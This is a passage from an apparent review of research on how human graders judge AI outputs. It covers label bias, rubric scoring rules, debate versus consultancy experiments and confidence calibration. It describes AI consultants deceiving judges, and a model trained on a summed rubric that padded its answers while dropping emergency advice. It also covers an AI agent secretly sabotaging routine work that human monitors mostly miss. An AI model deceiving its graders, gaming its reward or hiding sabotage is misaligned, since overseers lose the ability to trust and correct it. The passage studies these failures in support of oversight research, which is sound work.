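A grader may also know, or think they know, who produced an output. Chen, Ren and Guo (2026), in *Authority cues and metacognitive miscalibration in linguistic judgment*, asked 180 Chinese students to review twelve translations from English. A label attributed each translation to a senior professional or an undergraduate, or gave no information about the translator. The labels were false, and different students saw the same translation with different labels. None of the translations came from AI, so the results apply to AI outputs only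 by inference.

On a 7-point scale, students rated translations with the expert label 0.28 points higher than unlabelled ones, and translations with the undergraduate label 0.22 points lower than unlabelled ones. They also decided whether to revise each of 72 marked passages, half of which contained an error, and stated their confidence in each decision.

| Compared with no label | Odds of missing an error | Odds of changing a correct passage |
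|---|---|---|
| Expert label | 62% higher | 32% lower |
| Undergraduate label | 26% lower | 75% higher |

An additive rule could produce this pattern. A student who gives every expert translation a fixed bonus will leave more passages unchanged, which is right only when the passages contain no errors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such a bonus would be reasonable outside the experiment, because professionals usually make fewer errors than undergraduates.

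Overall, the students were right 69% of the time and stated 75% confidence. The expert label increased their overconfidence by about 7.5 points on passages with errors but had no reliable effect on correct ones. The undergraduate label increased overconfidence by about 6 points on correct passages. Chen and colleagues conclude that labels distort people's sense of how reliable their own decisions are.

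The experiment suggests that students' confidence didn't fall enough when a label led them to make more mistakes. It doesn't show that the labels raised confidence, because the analysis used the difference between confidence and accuracy. For example, if students missed 30% of errors without a label, 62% higher odds of missing an error would mean they missed 41% with one. Overconfidence would then rise by 11 points, more than the observed rise, even if confidence stayed the same.

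The researchers also report that overconfidence statistically explains part of the labels' effect on missed errors. This explanation is nearly circular, because missing an error makes the decision inaccurate, which raises measured overconfidence even if confidence stays the same.

### When one criterion is necessary

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about sudden chest pain, and a grader scores the answer on five equally weighted criteria. One is that the answer tells the person to call an ambulance. The others cover things like clear wording and possible causes. An answer that meets only those other four gets 80% if the grader adds up the criteria, and zero if the grader requires all five. The grader could also use a gate, giving zero if the ambulance advice is missing and otherwise adding up the criteria.

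| Answer | Sum | All-or-nothing | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all five criteria | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lacks only the ambulance advice | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Lacks only clear wording | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Contains only the ambulance advice | 20% | 0% | 20% |

The sum and the all-or-nothing rule each give the dangerous answer and the badly worded one the same score. Only the gate gives them different scores. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses this kind of gate, giving zero if any essential criterion fails or if two are only partly met.

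Unequal weights can have the same effect when the grader only needs to pass or fail an answer. If the ambulance advice is worth 60% and each other criterion 10%, a pass mark of 60% admits exactly the answers that contain the advice. But the dangerous answer, which omits the advice and meets every other criterion, still scores 40%. This matters when developers use the score as a reward in training. Adding up the criteria is the default way to calculate such rewards, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), though other rules are also common.

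In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small model to give medical advice, using a summed rubric as the reward. Its score on the usual detailed checklists rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

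The researchers traced the cause to the reward by editing answers from the untrained model. Naming an additional medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. They then sorted the same criteria into groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. If an answer has a 50% chance of meeting each of two criteria in a group of three, meeting the third earns the group's credit only a quarter of the time. Naming an extra item no longer raised the reward, and training with the grouped criteria recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria.

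Having the judge score the whole checklist at once recovered nearly 40%, slightly more than grouping did. The best version also rewrote each group as a single description and named a failure that would void it, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, well below the untrained model's score. AI models did all the scoring, so these results show how combination rules affect training, not how human graders combine criteria.

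*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found no consistent improvement from changing the weights or arranging the criteria in a hierarchy when the criteria and the judgments on them stayed the same. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but changing the weights still lets a good score on one criterion make up for failure on another. Both results can hold if it matters whether a criterion is necessary, but not exactly how much it counts.

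### Agreement on the parts and on the whole

Splitting a verdict into criteria does not reliably make graders agree. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people who graded students' written answers often agreed more on the overall score than on individual criteria. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts checked whether AI answers to professional questions met specific criteria, and their agreement was 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to reduce many criteria to a few general impressions, and rewarded long answers with many references even when those references were not credible.

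Simpler questions may help judges agree. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between people and AI judges was about 20 points higher when each criterion had a yes-or-no answer than when it also allowed partial credit. Some of that gain is due to chance, because two graders who guess will agree more often with two options than with three.

Graders can agree and still be wrong, and adding up criteria can also make them seem to agree when they don't. Two graders may both give an answer about chest pain 80%, one because it doesn't advise calling an ambulance and the other because it is badly worded. If that advice were a gate, meaning any answer without it scores zero, the first grader would give the answer zero and the second would still give it 80%.

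## Graders' confidence and accuracy on AI outputs

Since 2023, several experiments have recorded both how sure people were of their verdict on an AI model's answer and whether the verdict was right. None varied whether the cues interacted, so they can show how closely graders' confidence follows their accuracy, but not whether interacting cues make the match worse.

Most of these experiments come from research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two copies of an AI system argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge doesn't know whether it is right.

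Some cues probably interact in both debate and consultancy, although nobody designed them to. In a debate, a claim deserves more trust if the opponent had a chance to refute it and failed. In a consultancy, an impressive argument should count for little if the adviser could have argued just as impressively for the other answer. A judge who gives every good argument the same weight misses both interactions.

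### Human experts and a judge who has not read the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges hard questions about science fiction stories. The experts had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from it. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as experts and judges. In some sessions GPT-4 replaced the human experts. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each of the two possible answers and chose whether to continue.

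| Experts | Setting | Sessions | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 |

With human experts, judges were right significantly more often after a debate than after a consultancy, and were better calibrated. A small part of the difference in calibration may come from sample size. A perfectly calibrated judge whose confidence was spread evenly from 50% to 100% would still show a calibration error of about 0.07 over 96 verdicts and 0.06 over 154, by chance alone. With GPT-4 as the expert, debate had no clear advantage in accuracy or in the calibration of final verdicts.

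In all four settings, judges were overconfident when they stated 90% to 100% confidence. In human debates, for example, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. Errors in the answer key may explain some of that gap, since the researchers estimated that even an ideal judge would agree with the key only about 92.5% of the time. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies.

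The last column of the table shows how much the confident mistakes cost. The researchers scored each judge by

score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × number of times the judge chose to continue

where p is the final probability that the judge gave to the right answer. Saying 50% at the outset and stopping there scores −1. In every setting except human debate, the average judge did worse than that.

The penalty for continuing is only part of the reason. In human consultancies, which lasted four rounds on average, it can account for about 0.2. Without it, the average score would be about −1.04, still below the −0.83 for a judge who was right 74% of the time and always said 74%. Even in human debates, the average without the penalty was −0.76 at best, compared with −0.63 for a judge who was right 84% of the time and always said 84%. The judges' confidence could still have carried information, because near-certain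 mistakes score so badly on a logarithmic scale (giving the right answer a 5% chance scores −4.3) that a few of them can outweigh everything gained from being more confident when right.

In a third of the mistaken debates, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so the debaters had no chance to respond to the judge's final reasoning. These judges apparently felt sure before seeing whether the other side could refute what had persuaded them. In 52% of the mistaken human consultancies, the judge failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. These judges never saw the cue, which is a different problem from missing an interaction between cues.

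Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges were right more often when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that catching GPT-4 in a clumsy lie gave judges strong evidence that its answer was wrong, whereas an honest GPT-4 could never fully remove their doubts. More skilled AI models might be harder to catch. Training models on human approval can also make people more likely to approve wrong answers that they cannot tell from right ones.

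The comparison between debate and consultancy was not well controlled, because the researchers started collecting debates several months before they introduced consultancy, and different people took part at different times. Judges also learned the right answer after each session, whereas graders of AI outputs often don't.

### AI debaters and a scale that ends at 95%

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions from the same collection of stories, but AI models did all the arguing. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. The researchers hired 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with the others and explained their verdicts best. In the main test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Every transcript ran for three rounds, so nobody could stop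 early.

Judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no expert. Their Brier scores were also better with debate. These judges were underconfident in debates, whereas the judges of human debates had been overconfident at the top of the confidence scale.

The accuracy figures show this directly. In debates where the judge only read the transcript, discarding every verdict below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were right. Since 88% of all the verdicts were right, the discarded ones must have been right about 77% of the time:

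(0.88 − 0.65 × 0.94) / 0.35 = 0.77

The judges stated less than 75% confidence in every discarded verdict, so they were underconfident about them. Part of the underconfidence elsewhere may come from the scale, which only allowed answers from 5% to 95%. A judge who was rightly certain would still have looked underconfident by 5 points.

Two cues in this experiment interacted by design, the quotations and the marks showing whether they matched the story. Software checked and marked each quotation, and the researchers told judges to trust only those that matched. Because this rule applied in every setting, comparing debate with consultancy does not show whether it made confidence harder to judge. In separate tests with AI judges, some models gave weight to unverified quotations despite the instruction.

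Khan and colleagues also let some judges question the debaters between rounds. This made no difference to accuracy, although judges could ask about exactly what they were unsure of.

### Longer explanations

Unlike debate judges, who choose between two answers, most people who use an AI model see one answer and must decide how much to believe it. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate how likely a model's answer was to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Their confidence tracked accuracy more closely when the explanation's wording reflected the model's own confidence.

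A reader who becomes more confident with every extra sentence would show the effect of length. Detail is a good sign only if it is accurate, so the effect may come from neglecting the interaction between the amount of detail and its accuracy. But it would also occur if length were unrelated to accuracy and people gave it too much weight. An experiment would have to vary both the amount and the accuracy of the added detail to separate these explanations.

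### Questioning a model that is usually right

In the debate and consultancy experiments, a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. People who grade a real AI model normally expect it to be right more often, and this expectation affects how they read its answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) therefore told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

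In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants first gave a probability on their own, then questioned the language model GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and finally revised their probability. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

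Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have done slightly better by always accepting the model's direct answer, which was right 75% of the time. Each participant had one question on which that answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants still got it right. On the other questions, participants must have been right about 82% of the time.

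Talking to the model made participants more confident in its direct answers on average, even when those answers were wrong, but the increase was larger when they were right. The odds participants gave to the model's answer rose by an average factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Someone who began at 50% would rise to about 82% for a right answer and 69% for a wrong one.

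The cues in these questions did not interact by design, but some participants caught the model's mistakes by combining its replies. In 40 of the 72 cases, they drew contradictory information out of the model, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or did both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. Two contradictory statements resemble interacting cues because each may look fine until the reader compares it with the other. Participants who found a contradiction generally lost confidence in the model's answer, a warning they would not get from a model that was consistently wrong. This is some evidence that confidence can reflect a combination of cues, at least when the combination is as noticeable as a contradiction.

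### Arguments for both answers

Half the participants also read an argument for each answer before they questioned the model. They were right more often than the other participants when the model's direct answer was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. Over all the questions, the two groups' accuracy did not differ reliably (73% with the arguments and 69% without).

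Yet the group that read both arguments had the worse Brier score, 0.376 compared with 0.329. (These scores may add the squared errors for both answers, as Brier's original formula does, so they are not comparable with those of the four doctors in the flu example.) Recchia and colleagues explain that people who had not read the arguments deferred to the model with more confidence, and the model was usually right.

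Higher average confidence cannot be the whole explanation. People who read the arguments moved towards the model's answer by the equivalent of going from 50% to 74%, and the others by the equivalent of going from 50% to 83%. If a model is right 75% of the time, someone who always gives its answer 83% would score slightly worse than someone who always gives it 74%, with a Brier score of 0.194 rather than 0.188 on the version that runs from 0 to 1. The groups probably also differed in how widely their confidence varied, or in which answers they doubted.

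Reading both sides thus seems to have helped people reject wrong answers, as an overseer would want, but to have made their probability estimates less accurate overall. If the model had been wrong more often, the same doubt might have improved both.

### Online research that strengthens a wrong belief

Participants in the first study had about seven minutes per question and could consult only the model. For the second, the researchers hired 106 freelancers, gave them 48 questions each over several weeks and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. They stated a probability before seeing the model's answer, after reading it and again after their research. The model was GPT-4, which answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half the participants also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

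After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers, so the research had some value, but in those cases it still moved people in the wrong direction on average. This happened even in the later part of the study, when participants earned a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer.

Their final accuracy was 74% without the list of points and 73% with it. Ten other people, who did the research without seeing any AI answer, were also right 73% of the time. Two of them beat all 106 people in the main study, but ten people are too few to show that the AI answers made people less accurate.

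Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. This could have happened on a question that asked which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The sentences differed in a single word, which meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. The model listed six points to check, including the phrase for "At the funeral, I" and the construction for "can only", which were the same in both sentences. Confirming these two points would show that the model had explained them correctly, but not which translation was better.

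A person who gains a little confidence from each confirmed claim would end up surer of the model's answer without having tested it. McKenzie's account of the neglected alternative predicts the same mistake. The mistake would be worse if the claims interact. For example, if an answer depends on a chain of six steps, confirming five of them is no reason to trust it when the sixth is false. The study did not separate these possibilities, and the legal and surgical questions may have worked differently from the Lojban ones.

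Experts thought that only about 40% of the points on the list would usefully guide a layperson's research. In the first part of the study, people with the list were right slightly less often than people without it.

### Confidence after debates about science

In a debate, the opponent has a reason to point out the false step to the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent comparison of debate with consultancy, using Claude Opus 4.5 for all the debaters and consultants. The 507 participants judged statements about ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror molecules. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for exploratory research into them.

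Participants chose one of two statements and rated their confidence from 0 (not at all confident) to 100 (extremely confident). They then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and answered again. Some later discussed the question with other participants or with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

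| What happened between the two answers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51% | 49% | 57 | 73 |
| Debate | 41% | 58% | 58 | 68 |
| Discussion with other people, after a debate | 63% | 62% | 66 | 71 |
| Discussion with two AI models, after a debate | 54% | 57% | 71 | 76 |

Consultancy produced the largest rise in confidence but no gain in accuracy. The consultancy and debate groups started out about equally confident, but by the end the consultancy group was over 5 points more confident and 9 points less accurate than the debate group. This comparison doesn't require the ratings to be probabilities, because both groups used the same scale.

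The 9-point difference in final accuracy between the debates and the consultancies is less secure than it looks in the table. Only 92 people took part in the debates and 80 in the consultancies, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The debate group also had more room to improve because it started at 41%, though its rise to 58% was statistically significant. After the debate, 21% of participants had switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and only 4% had switched the other way. In the consultancies, switches in the two directions nearly balanced, at 20% and 23%.

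Discussion after a debate also raised confidence without reliably improving accuracy. People may take others' agreement as a sign that they are right, much as Koriat thinks they take agreement among their own considerations.

The answer key is a possible weakness because no specialists checked the finished pairs, although the researchers took the true statements from sources such as NASA. For one topic, the statement labeled true is that 3D printing has enabled people to fabricate human organs, but whether this is true depends on what counts as an organ.

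Nothing in the study's design made one cue change the meaning of another. The difficulty came mainly from unfamiliar facts, and Carro and colleagues describe the questions as structurally simple. Hearing one side at length may therefore be enough to explain why confidence rose after consultancy, without assuming that judges neglected an interaction between cues.

### Keeping only the confident verdicts

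If graders are more confident when they are right, someone who relies on them can keep the confident verdicts and send the rest to another grader. Carro and colleagues tested this on the pooled verdicts of people who had read a debate. Overall, 61.3% of the verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence rating of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy to only 75.0% and kept 27.6% of the verdicts.

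The increase shows that the ratings had some resolution, because verdicts with higher ratings were right more often. It does not show whether the ratings were calibrated, because filtering depends only on their order. If every participant had reported half as much confidence, a threshold of 37.5 would keep the same verdicts as a threshold of 75 does now, and 74.0% of them would still be right.

A participant who was guessing could reasonably enter 0, as on Bonder and Gopher's scale, so a rating of 75 need not mean a 75% chance of being right. The judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues stated probabilities, so the same kind of filtering could reveal both their underconfidence and their resolution.

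The published figures also allow a rough comparison of resolution. In the pooled sample, the verdicts with a rating below 85 must have been right about 56% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest. Treating these as two groups in Murphy's formula gives a resolution of

0.276 × (0.750 − 0.613)² + 0.724 × (0.561 − 0.613)² ≈ 0.007

The same calculation for Khan's judges, with their threshold of 75%, also gives a resolution of about 0.007. On this crude measure, the two sets of judges were about equally good at separating their right verdicts from their wrong ones, although one set was right 88% of the time and the other 61%. Both values are minimums, since dividing the ratings more finely could only raise them. The doctor who sees the interaction in the flu example has a resolution of 0.04.

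A confidence filter can only remove mistakes that the grader has some doubt about. In the pooled sample, a quarter of the most confident verdicts were wrong. If graders miss an interaction without noticing anything wrong, their mistakes may pass the threshold along with their correct verdicts.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Confidence ratings can also help combine several people's verdicts. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate separately. They compared a simple majority vote with a method that added up the confidence ratings on each side. If two people choose one statement with ratings of 40 and 50, and a third chooses the other with a rating of 95, the second method selects the third person's choice by 95 to 90.

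The majority was right in 45 groups (62.5%) and the weighted vote in 47 (65.3%), so the experiment provides hardly any evidence that weighting itself helps. Voting seems to have contributed more. In the three experiments that supplied the voters, about 59% of individual verdicts after a debate were right. If three people who are each right 59% of the time make independent mistakes, their majority is right 63% of the time, close to the observed 62.5%.

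Unlike filtering, a weighted vote depends on the size of the ratings as well as their order. In the example above, halving only the third person's rating would reverse the outcome. Adding up the ratings also makes poor use of them when they are in fact probabilities. Suppose three judges are calibrated and independent. Two choose answer A with 60% confidence each, and the third chooses B with 90%. The sum favours A by 120 to 90. But the first two judges' combined odds for A are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, while the third judge's odds for B are 9 to 1. If the answers were equally likely beforehand, B has an 80% chance of being right. The ideal weight is the logarithm of each judge's odds, which gives a highly confident judge much more influence than the simple sum does.

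Neither kind of weighting helps if the people who are wrong are also the most confident, as they were on Koriat's deceptive pairs of drawings. If most graders miss the same interaction and one notices it, a weighted vote would correct the group only if that grader was much more confident than the others. This experiment's groups were not designed to include such cases.

### When to rely on the person

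Confidence can also help decide whether a person or an AI model should answer a question. Xu and colleagues tried this with more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini. Participants mostly answered questions instead of grading the model's answers, so the results apply only partly to graders. Some tasks were closer to grading, because people had to detect deception or sabotage, including by AI systems.

The researchers combined the answers of up to three people by majority vote and averaged the confidence of those who agreed with the majority. The majority answers were right 49.9% of the time, with an expected calibration error of 0.158 and a Brier score of 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.250 for always saying 50%. When the researchers used other items to convert the ratings into probabilities, the Brier score fell to 0.222. The ratings therefore contained useful information, but the raw ratings'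 poor calibration cancelled it out.

GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the items. On another 8.9%, it was wrong and the people were right, so always choosing the correct verdict when they disagreed would have given about 78% accuracy. The best rule for choosing between them based on confidence reached 69.3%, but the study was too small to distinguish that 0.4-point gain from chance. The researchers attribute the small gain mainly to the model's confidence, which was often about as high for its wrong answers as for its right ones. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance.

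People also had trouble correcting the model when they saw its suggestions. When the model's confidence was low, the researchers showed participants its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Participants' accuracy rose by 17 points where the model's own answer was right, but by only 5 points, an unreliable gain, where it was wrong. They tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

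In the sabotage task, participants had to decide whether an AI agent had secretly done something harmful while carrying out an ordinary job, and their majority verdicts were right only 42% of the time. They tended to spot actions that looked suspicious in themselves, such as familiar signs of fraud, while GPT-5-mini was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations. Interacting cues may partly explain this, because a routine step can be harmless in one job and harmful in another, and a judge who considers each step separately could easily miss the sabotage. But the researchers did not vary whether a step's harm depended on the job, and people may have missed the sabotage because they did not understand the technical steps. All the participants were laypeople, and a programmer checking the same records might be more accurate and better able to tell when to be unsure.
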